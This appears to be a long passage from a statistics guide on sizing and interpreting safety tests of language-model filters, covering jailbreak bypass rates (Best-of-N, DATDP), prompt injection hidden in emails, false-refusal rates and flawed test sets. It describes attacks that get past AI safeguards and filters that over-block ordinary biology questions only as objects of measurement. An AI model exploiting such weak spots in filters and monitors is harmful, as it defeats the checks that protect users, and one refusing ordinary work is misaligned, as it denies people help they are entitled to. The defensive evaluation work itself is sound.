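Repeated runs are the easiest kind of clustering to overlook because they inflate the count with little effort. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a test of the model's refusals. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, for a total of 1,640. In four cases, the model's response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

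Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. This interval is for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. Users receive responses, so the share of responses that are harmful also matters. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, that share was between 4 and 20 of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card does not give the exact number, but it reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are correlated.

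Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses would be a mistake because they are different units. The resulting two-sided 95% interval, about 0.07% to 0.62%, would also be far narrower than the data support. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. No result included the information about correlation needed to interpret it.

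More runs per prompt do help somewhat. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Running each question *K* times divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, with yes-or-no scores and difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises averaging the runs for each question and then calculating the standard error across questions.

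Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) used a simpler check in *Mind the GAP*, which tested whether the wording of a model's instructions changes how often it attempts forbidden actions with its tools, such as querying private records. They ran every configuration three times and pooled the runs. Of 18 planned comparisons, 16 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the pooled analysis treated the three runs as independent, which made the standard errors too small. So they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, cutting the sample for each model and type of instruction from about 252 to about 84, and repeated this with 100 random selections. Thirteen of the 16 results held up, and the three that did not were the smallest effects.

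This check is easy to apply and explain, but it removes only the correlation between repeated runs. The remaining 84 configurations are two wordings of each of 42 scenarios, so some clustering is left.

The same reasoning applies to the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. If all 720 trials were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.42%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, there were effectively only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 4.1%.

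### A worked case with 1,045 prompts

DATDP is a good case for these methods because its published results are unusually complete. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (*Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, 2025) built this safety filter to stop Best-of-N, an automated attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a harmful request until one succeeds.

DATDP is an input filter that has a language model decide whether the user's prompt asks for something dangerous or tries to trick the main model. The deciding model explains its reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no". Since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, DATDP asks it 5 times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 times if it is Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. The filter blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which takes at least 2 "yes" votes out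 of 5, or 9 out of 25. The votes combine into one decision, so each prompt counts as one trial regardless of the number of votes.

Armstrong and colleagues tested both versions on six sets of prompts. The basic set was 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The second was 1,045 altered prompts that had worked against leading models, published by the team that invented Best-of-N. For the third and fourth, Armstrong and colleagues made 795,000 altered prompts, 5,000 per request, and tried them on Llama 3 8B without the filter. They then randomly drew 1,000 of the 26,946 that succeeded and 1,000 of those that failed. The fifth set had ten new alterations of each request, and the sixth was 250 ordinary prompts to check for false refusals. The table gives the number of prompts each version blocked, with the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the block rate in brackets.

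| Test set | Prompts | Blocked, Claude version | Blocked, Llama version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful requests | 159 | 159 (97.71% to 100%) | 157 (95.53% to 99.85%) |
| Published jailbreaks | 1,045 | 1,045 (99.65% to 100%) | 1,045 (99.65% to 100%) |
| Own alterations that had succeeded | 1,000 | 999 (99.44% to 100%) | 998 (99.28% to 99.98%) |
| Own alterations that had failed | 1,000 | 995 (98.84% to 99.84%) | 1,000 (99.63% to 100%) |
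| Ten fresh alterations per request | 1,590 | 1,589 (99.65% to 100%) | 1,589 (99.65% to 100%) |
| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0 (0% to 1.46%) | 1 (0.01% to 2.21%) |

The false refusal rates are less certain than the block rates for altered prompts because the set of ordinary prompts is much smaller. Even the Claude version, which blocked none of the 250 ordinary prompts, could have a false refusal rate as high as one in 68, the upper limit of the two-sided interval.

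The second row gives the headline result, no bypasses in 1,045 prompts. The two-sided 95% upper limit on the bypass rate is therefore 1 − 0.025^(1/1045), or 0.35%, so the published interval of 99.65% to 100% is arithmetically correct. But the interval assumes the prompts are independent, and all 1,045 are altered versions of at most 159 requests, an average of at least 6.6 prompts per request.

With 159 clusters of 6.6 prompts and an *r* of 0.3, the design effect is about 2.7 and the effective sample size about 391. The two-sided 95% upper limit rises to roughly 0.9%. If *r* is 1, the effective sample size is 159 and the upper limit is about 2.3%, the same as for the 159 unaltered requests. These figures are approximate and assume clusters of equal size. The upper limits would be higher if the clusters were uneven or if there were fewer than 159 distinct requests. For an *r* of 0.3, the beta-binomial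 model gives a smaller upper limit of about 0.7%.

*r* cannot be estimated from the clean set, but the Claude version's misses elsewhere suggest that it is above 0. Its five misses among the alterations that had failed against Llama came from three requests, with two misses each from two of them and one from the third. If each miss had been equally likely to fall on any of the 159 requests, this much overlap would happen in about 1 in 1,000 tests. An *r* of 1 is also implausible, because in the set with ten alterations per request, each version missed a single prompt and blocked the other nine alterations of the same request.

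Clustering therefore weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, since a bypass rate of 2.3% would still mean that the filter stops nearly all prompts of this kind. The selection of prompts is a bigger limitation. The 1,045 prompts had succeeded against models without DATDP in front of them, so they weren't selected for getting past it. They may even be easier for DATDP to catch than plain requests. The Llama version missed 2 of the 159 unaltered requests and none of the 1,045 altered ones, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the alterations themselves look suspicious to the filter. The interval estimates how often DATDP misses prompts that beat other systems, not how often repeated attempts against DATDP itself would succeed.

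### Errors outside the interval

Biased selection can make the result meaningless without changing the calculation. Suppose three of the invented developer's 50 prompts get through on the first run. The staff adjust the filter until it blocks all three, run the same 50 prompts again and report a clean test. The one-sided 95% upper bound is still 5.8%, although the staff have fitted the filter to the prompts. The formula also gives 5.8% if they write 80 prompts and keep only the 50 that the filter blocks.

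Graders can miss bypasses. If a grader misses one in five, a test with no recorded bypasses limits only the rate of bypasses the grader would catch, and the one-sided upper bound on the true bypass rate rises from 5.8% to about 7.3%. The size of this correction is hard to know, because the six automated graders that Ma and colleagues compared agreed only moderately with one another.

The calculation doesn't cover future attacks, because *p* is the bypass rate for the kinds of prompt in the test. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed attack scripts and acknowledge that attackers who adapt remain an open problem. If someone finds a new disguise that usually gets past the invented developer's filter, the bound of 5.8% for the old ones can still be correct. Testing another 5,000 prompts with the old disguises would lower that bound but wouldn't reveal the new one.

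## Choosing the sample size before testing

A developer can use the formula that gives a bound of 5.8% for 50 blocked prompts to calculate how many prompts it needs for a chosen bound, before anyone writes them. Showing that one filter's bypass rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts if none gets through, but it takes thousands to show that a new filter has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Bounding one filter's bypass rate

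Let *p* be the lowest bypass rate that the developer considers unacceptable, and suppose it will release the filter only if the test finds no bypasses. To keep the chance of false certification, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* independent trials, at or below 5%, the developer needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

Limits of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% require 29, 59, 299 and 2,995 prompts.

A plan that allows no bypasses also rejects many good filters. A filter that lets through one attack in 1,000 is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing a 299-prompt test. The developer can reduce that risk by using more prompts and allowing one or two bypasses. With 473 prompts and one bypass allowed, a filter that lets through 1% of attacks still passes less than 5% of the time, while the better filter passes 92% of the time. With 628 prompts and two bypasses allowed,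 the better filter passes 97% of the time.

The developer has to decide before testing how many bypasses it will allow. If it plans to allow none in 299 prompts, but sees one and decides to tolerate it, the chance of passing a filter with a 1% bypass rate rises from 5% to 20%.

### Detecting a difference between two filters

To compare two filters on separate sets of prompts, the developer needs to guess both bypass rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of prompts for each filter is then approximately

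*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *z*_α sets the risk of reporting a difference between equally good filters. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The value of *z*_β sets the power, and is 0.84 for 80%.

Suppose the old filter lets through 20% of one kind of attack and the new one lets through 10%. The first factor is 7.85, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01, so each filter needs about 200 prompts. With only 50 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 percentage points, and the observed gap has to reach about 14 points to count as significant. The power is then about 29%, so a developer who had halved the bypass rate would usually fail to get a significant result.

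Small improvements take many items to detect because the formula divides by the squared difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a worked example from a related problem, measuring how often a grader's verdict flips when its instructions are reworded. About 5% of verdicts flip even when nothing changes. Detecting a rise of five points above that baseline takes about 185 items, and a rise of three points takes 477. The study had 200 to 500 items per model, and only one model had enough to detect the three-point rise.

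### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight published test suites to check whether each had enough prompts to detect a 50% cut in the rate of harmful model outputs, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of tests for each combination of suite size and harm rate, and counted how often the one-sided test detected the cut. The calculations apply equally to filter bypasses.

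No suite had 80% power to detect a cut in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The formula above gives the same figures. So many prompts are needed because 520 yield only about five harmful outputs at a 1% rate and two or three at 0.5%, and counts that small often overlap by chance. When Kaur assumed a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

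The same suites are much better at bounding a single rate. The table gives the probability of finding no harmful outputs at various true rates. The column for 50 prompts is added here for the invented developer and uses Kaur's formula.

| True rate | 50 prompts | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
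| 0.1% | 95.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A run with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, with a false certification risk of 0.5%. If the limit is 0.1%, the same test would pass an unacceptable system more often than not. None of the eight suites is large enough to bring the risk at that limit below 5%.

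The harm rates are the weakest part of the audit because Kaur assumed them rather than measuring them. The 8% rate comes from a 2022 study of attacks on language models, but Kaur names no study for the 1% rate. Kaur calls these starting points "defensible rather than authoritative". The suites also serve different purposes. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure false refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur put them on one scale because developers cite all of them to support similar claims. The percentages therefore describe what a test of each size could detect at an assumed rate and do not rank the suites by quality.

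Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. APIsec sells security testing, so it could benefit if customers decide they need more of it. That is a reason to check the calculations. Anyone can do so using the published formulas, and the calculations are correct.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The probability that a filter with a clean result is bad depends on how likely it was to be bad before the test and how often a good filter would pass, as well as on the risk of false certification. A low risk of false certification is therefore not enough to establish that this probability is low.

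Kaur compares a bad filter, with bypass rate *p*, to an acceptable one with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result from the bad filter divided by its probability from the acceptable one. For a clean test it is

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds that the filter is bad by this ratio gives the odds after the test. With *p* = 1% and the invented developer's 50 prompts, the ratio is 0.78, so someone who started at even odds would lower the probability that the filter is bad from 50% to 44%. After 520 clean prompts, the ratio would be 0.073 and the probability about 7%.

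Kaur uses these formulas to make a table of how many clean prompts each claim requires. The column headings are the unacceptable rates.

| Claim after a clean test | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the 95% upper bound for this sample size | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds that the filter is bad have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
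| A bad filter would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The hypothetical developer can make only the claim in the top row. The three rows about odds also depend on which filter counts as acceptable. If the comparison is with a filter that never fails, a tenfold fall in the odds at a 1% failure rate would take 230 prompts instead of 458, because a bad filter is easier to distinguish from a perfect one than from one that sometimes fails.

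How far the odds that the filter is bad must fall depends on the harm each error would do. Let *L* be the harm from releasing a bad filter divided by the harm from delaying a good one. Releasing is expected to do no more harm than delaying when the odds that the filter is bad are at most 1/*L*. If the odds before testing are *O*, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*). In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a delay. The regulator needs a ratio of at most 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%.

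The rule is sound, but the sample size it gives can depend mostly on the prior. If the same regulator started from odds of one to ten, 458 prompts would be enough. At one to 100, it would need no test. A developer confident in its own filter could use the formula to justify very little testing, so a report should state both *L* and *O* and give reasons for them. A delay also mostly harms the developer, while a bad release may mostly harm other people.

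### When one bypass outweighs a clean test

The table gives the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that the filter is bad. One bypass changes this factor because the bad filter is twice as likely as the acceptable one to let any given prompt through.

| Unacceptable rate | 50 prompts, none through | 50 prompts, one through | 520 prompts, none through | 520 prompts, one through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
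| 1% | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.88 | 1.77 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 1.995 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The further the factor is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. Kaur finds that a clean test and a single bypass are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 1.4% for 50. At lower rates, the bypass is stronger evidence. It nearly doubles the odds, while a clean test hardly changes them because even a bad filter would probably pass.

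Between the crossing rate of 0.13% and about twice that, 0.27%, a clean test lowers the odds that the filter is bad by more than a single bypass raises them. Above 0.27%, a single bypass also lowers those odds, though by less than a clean test does. For example, a filter with a 1% bypass rate should let through about five of 520 prompts, so finding only one is evidence against a rate that high.

Kaur also shows that better attacks can replace a larger sample. The value of a testing method depends on how much more often it succeeds against a bad system than against an acceptable one. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's whole attack campaign, counted as one trial, succeeds 90% of the time against bad systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts at a 0.1% rate needs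 about 4,400 clean results to match that. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, its failure would carry no information. To estimate the success rate against bad systems, a developer has to run the same campaign on a system it knows is weak, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes this rate.

When failures are very rare, adding more prompts is no longer practical. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If the unacceptable failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test of that size with no failures cannot halve the odds that the filter is unacceptable. The 100,000 limit is a judgement. A language model can easily generate that many prompts, but it is much harder to generate that many that are not variations on a few hundred ideas.

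### Running both filters on the same prompts

A developer comparing two filters can use many fewer prompts by testing both on the same set. Some prompts are hard for any filter, and if the filters are tested on separate sets, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Miller calls the gain in precision from using the same prompts "free" because it only requires analyzing existing results differently.

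The standard analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the filters disagree. Let *b* be the number of prompts that only the new filter blocks and *c* the number that only the old one blocks. If the filters are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to count toward *b* or *c*. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

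For planning, let *d* be the expected share of prompts on which the filters disagree and *δ* the difference between their bypass rates. The required number of prompts is approximately

*N* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

In the earlier example, the new filter cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%. If the two filters' failures are unrelated, they disagree on 26% of prompts, and the test needs about 200 prompts. This is half the 400 needed for two separate sets, because each prompt tests both filters. If the new filter blocks everything the old one did and also fixes half of its failures, they disagree on only 10% of prompts, and 71 prompts are enough. If the new filter fixes failures on 12% of prompts but fails on 2% that the old one blocked, they disagree on 14%, and the test needs 103 prompts.

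The developer has to estimate *d* before the test, perhaps from earlier versions of the filter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the power of McNemar's test depends on the size of the test, the expected difference, and how often the two systems agree.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied paired and unpaired sample-size formulas to 40 comparisons between small language models on ability tests. The paired formula required fewer questions in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also found that common software can lead users to choose too small a sample. For two systems scoring 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, the correct number is 1,028 questions. Three of the five formulas and calculators compared give 736 for each system. A user who then applies the textbook adjustment for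 pairing gets 515, about half the correct number.

When there are few disagreements, the method of calculating the *p*-value also matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The "exact" version lost power because it was too conservative, with a false alarm rate that never rose above 3.7% against a target of 5%. The simple version above exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by much. A compromise called the mid-*p* test never exceeded 5% and had nearly the power of the simple version. Arawjo also recommends it for comparing two systems on fewer than 100 items.

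### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a large paired comparison in August 2026, when it made the action filter the default in Claude Code. Before that, the agent asked users to approve its commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the filter, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%).

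Anthropic gives the number of disagreements in each direction, 800 and 6, and the other two figures follow from the totals.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Filter allowed | 110 | 6 |

McNemar's statistic is (800 − 6)/√806, or about 28, far beyond 1.96. If the trials are independent, the filter's advantage is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 73 to 78. Pairing contributed little, because the filter was only slightly more likely to catch a command that testers caught than one they missed. Twenty people, rather than 1,053, would almost certainly have been enough to reveal a gap this wide. The larger sample was more useful for a secondary finding, that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

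Anthropic does not state how many distinct commands it used. This matters less for the human result, since 1,053 different people made the decisions. But the filter would probably treat the same command much the same way each time. If there were only nine commands, used equally often, a filter that always blocked eight of them would also score 89%. The 95% interval for its block rate on new commands would then run from about 52% to 99.7%, instead of 87% to 91%. The filter's lead over the testers is large enough that it would probably still hold, but the 89% figure would be much less certain.

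Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the filter and the testers blocked in the study, so the comparison leaves out false refusals.

### Sizing the harmless side

A test of false refusals needs its own sample size, often a larger one, because acceptable error rates are lower. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000, a developer must test 2,995 harmless prompts and find no errors. A filter with half that false refusal rate would fail this test about 78% of the time. To give that filter at least an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 19,500 prompts and can allow up to 12 errors.

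Published tests are often far smaller. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used sets of 100 and 400 harmless prompts. Even with no errors, these sets would give upper bounds on the error rate of 3.0% and 0.75%. They were large enough for that study because the false refusal rates were high. A defence that primed the model to refuse led to false refusals on 39% of the smaller set (95% interval 30% to 49%) and 86% of the larger one (82% to 89%).

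The difference between those two sets also shows that a single false refusal rate can be misleading. The filters in Anthropic's 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one public benchmark and 26% from a harder one. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its family of filters stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries in real traffic, but only 0.1% to 0.6% of queries that included other media such as images. A developer that expects chemists among its users should plan a separate sample of chemistry questions, since ordinary conversations will contain too few.

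The easiest way to get a large sample is to use real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusal rates on all traffic in the first week after deployment, which requires little labelling. When nearly all requests are harmless, the overall refusal rate usually overestimates the false refusal rate, because some refusals are correct, and can underestimate it only slightly. But developers can't measure this rate before launch unless they run the filter silently alongside the live system.

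### Stopping early

Sample-size formulas assume that the developer runs the planned number of prompts and then looks at the result. Suppose instead that the developer runs batches of 50 prompts, dismisses any batch with a bypass as a rehearsal, and reports the first batch without one. A filter that lets through one attack in 20 has a 7.7% chance of passing any single batch, but a 55% chance of passing at least one of ten.

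*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to be valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals, remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever it stops testing. The extra width means that the evaluator needs more questions. For one set of closely ranked models, Kotawala found that a test designed for continuous monitoring needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

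If the plan allows no bypasses, the developer can stop testing and fail the filter at the first one, because the remaining prompts could not change the verdict. Stopping early to pass the filter requires a stricter rule.

To decide when to stop testing, a developer can update the likelihood ratio of the unacceptable bypass rate to the acceptable one after every prompt, and pass the filter once the ratio falls to 0.05. A filter at the unacceptable rate will then pass at most 5% of the time, no matter how long the test continues. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a filter with no bypasses passes after 595 prompts, compared with 299 in a fixed test. Each bypass doubles the ratio, and the filter has to block about 138 more prompts to offset it. The guarantee fails if the developer changes the filter during the test or starts again after a bad run.

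Other stopping rules are based on precision, and these need care when failures are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends a test once the estimate reaches a precision chosen by the user. In nine trial settings, with the target set at a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide, it would have cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. But an interval five points wide can include bypass rates of both 0.1% and 4%, so Pilditch added a safeguard that requires five times the precision when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The lowest rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so those trials did not test the safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately.

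### Many categories and many comparisons

A large test set can still contain too few prompts of each kind of harm. If the hypothetical developer divided its 50 prompts equally among ten kinds, it would have five of each, and blocking all five would give an upper bound of 45% on the miss rate for that kind. Getting a bound of 1% for every kind would take 299 blocked prompts of each, or 2,990 in all. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, the developer would need 528 of each.

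*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* uses 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, but six of the categories contain only ten prompts each. A filter that blocked all ten prompts in one of these categories could still have a bypass rate of up to 26% for that kind of attack. Ten prompts can therefore reveal a large weakness but are too few to show that a filter is strong.

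The same study compared ten filters in all 45 possible pairs. At the 5% level, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all ten filters were equally good. The study therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing 5% by 45 and requiring a *p*-value below 0.0011. This makes chance findings less likely but reduces power. To keep 80% power with 45 comparisons, a test needs about 2.1 times as many prompts as it would for a single comparison. A developer that cares about only three comparisons should name them before testing and correct for only those three.

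### Power calculated after the test

Some researchers calculate power after a disappointing result, using the difference they observed. Suppose ten of 50 prompts get past the old filter and five of a separate 50 get past the new one. The *p*-value is about 0.16, so the difference isn't significant. Putting the observed rates of 20% and 10% into the power formula gives a power of 29%, and the developer may be tempted to report that the new filter is better but the test was too weak to prove it.

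*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that observed power, which is calculated from a test's own result, adds no information because the *p*-value completely determines it for a given test. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%, and less significant results have lower observed power. The calculation is even less informative for the developer's 50 blocked prompts. The observed bypass rate is 0%, and calculating power from that rate means assuming that the filter never fails, so the test has no chance of detecting a bypass.

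The 29% figure was useful before the test, when the developer was assuming rates of 20% and 10% and could still have written more prompts. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the case against observed power does not extend to every power analysis that researchers run after collecting data. Kaur's audit, for example, examines existing suites but uses assumed rates and the suites' sizes, not their results.

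Hoenig and Heisey would still not use such a figure to interpret a particular result, because a confidence interval is better for that. For the two filters, the 95% interval for the reduction in the bypass rate runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the new filter could be slightly worse than the old one or much better.

A developer may also want to show that two filters are about equally good, for instance when the new one is cheaper to run. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough test will rarely find a significant difference between any two filters. Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test instead. The developer chooses the largest difference it would consider negligible, then checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. If both filters let through 10% of attacks and the margin is five percentage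 points, the test needs about 620 prompts per filter for 80% power.

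## Building a test set the filter has not been fitted to

The formulas for intervals and sample sizes assume that the test prompts played no part in building the filter. A developer can break that assumption without being dishonest, and writing more prompts does not fix the problem.

### How a developer's own prompts favour its filter

Engineers who write test prompts for their own filter will tend to write the attacks they trained it to recognise, such as fictional framings, and will probably overlook the same attacks in the test as they did in the filter. This problem shows up when the block rate drops on prompts written to the same brief by someone who has never seen the filter.

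Test prompts can also resemble the training prompts because both came from the same source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The filters were simple classifiers that read the internal activations of a language model. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others.

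A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset is often enough to classify the prompt correctly. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a reader cannot correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

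The source that a filter and its test set share can be a language model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested a small Mistral model as a filter and found a block rate of about 97%, far higher than the other filters' rates. A different Mistral model had generated about a third of the harmful prompts. After a model from outside the test paraphrased those prompts, the Mistral filter's block rate fell to 94%, while the other filters' rates hardly changed. A developer that uses one model to generate both its training attacks and its test attacks should expect a similar bias.

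Tuning settings on the test items raises the score more predictably. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a filter's instructions on the same 50 prompts. Each wording would block 90% of new prompts, and each misses prompts independently of the others. There is then a 91% chance that the best of the 20 blocks at least 48 of the 50 prompts (96%). The developer keeps that wording and reports its score, but it will still block only about 90% of new prompts.

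Easy prompts can inflate the count. If a simple list of banned words would stop 40 of the invented developer's 50 prompts, only the other ten test anything more than that list, and stopping all ten gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. The developer can find the easy prompts by running the whole set through a crude filter, or through the main model with no filter. For *BioTIER*, a benchmark of biology questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent 398 harmful prompts to 52 models. Only ten prompts were obvious enough that every model refused them in at least seven of ten runs.

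Unreported failures are the hardest to detect. A reader may notice that the developer tested "version 7" and published nothing about the other six versions, but the developer can remove even that clue by renaming the final version.

### Five instructions and 128 laboratory questions

In 2025 Aligned AI, the company behind DATDP, tried to use the same kind of prompted filter against weapons research. It tested the filter on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that OpenAI had used to measure its models' practical knowledge of biology. The questions don't mention weapons, and most people who ask such questions are doing ordinary research. But the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon, so the team wanted the filter to block all 128 questions.

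The filter was Claude with an instruction describing what to block. The team tried five instructions:

| What the instruction told Claude to block | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything dangerous to answer, or meant to trick a model | under 8% |
| Anything that would worry a named AI safety writer with a strong security mindset | about a third |
| Detailed information in a scientific field that could help create weapons of mass destruction | 12.5% |
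| Detailed information in a field whose experts could conceivably contribute to such weapons | 64% |
| Detailed information in a field related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear research | 100% |

The team thought the last two instructions should have had the same effect. They suggested that the word "weapons" had made Claude look for an explicit connection to weaponry. They also acknowledged that such large effects from small changes showed some instability.

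If the team had chosen a single instruction before the test, blocking all 128 questions would put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 2.3%. But if a team tries five instructions that each miss 2.3% of questions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one blocks all 128 is 23%, compared with 5% for a single instruction.

A Bonferroni correction for five attempts would raise the bound to 3.5%. That bound would be valid if the team had fixed its five instructions in advance, but the team appears to have revised the wording in response to earlier results. If it would have kept rewording until every question was blocked, it was likely to get a clean run eventually, whether or not the final instruction worked on new questions. Nobody can calculate a valid interval without knowing what the team would have done after other results. The team could have avoided this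 problem by choosing the instruction on 64 of the questions and testing it once on the other 64. If all 64 test questions had been blocked, the result would have given a valid bound of 4.6%, assuming independent questions.

The final instruction may well block nearly all new laboratory questions because it covers almost any detailed question about biology, but that breadth is also a problem. One reader objected that the team had measured recall (the block rate) but not precision (the share of blocked prompts that are dangerous).

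The team replied that the filter had blocked none of their mundane prompts. They agreed that the test also needed questions between mundane prompts and research useful for weapons, but did not know what those would be, because laboratory skill inherently serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. In saying so, they conceded most of the objection. Prompts unrelated to biology cannot show whether the filter would also block a student's question about growing plant cells, and the final instruction suggests that it would.

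Fomin ran a similar comparison but also counted false alarms. A small Llama model acted as the filter, looking for malicious commands hidden in emails and other data under four different instructions. Across 10,054 prompts, detection ranged from 11% to 93%, depending on the instruction. With the instruction that gave the highest detection, the filter also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for the instruction that gave the lowest. It flagged 91% of the messages in one collection of harmless emails. A developer who looked only at detection would have picked an instruction that makes the filter unusable for email.

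### How filters do on prompts new to them

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% accurate on 145 new prompts that the study's author wrote for the test.

Accuracy also counts harmless prompts correctly let through, and the two sets have different mixes. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. The published totals make it possible to work out approximate block rates for the harmful prompts alone:

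| Filter | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 points | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

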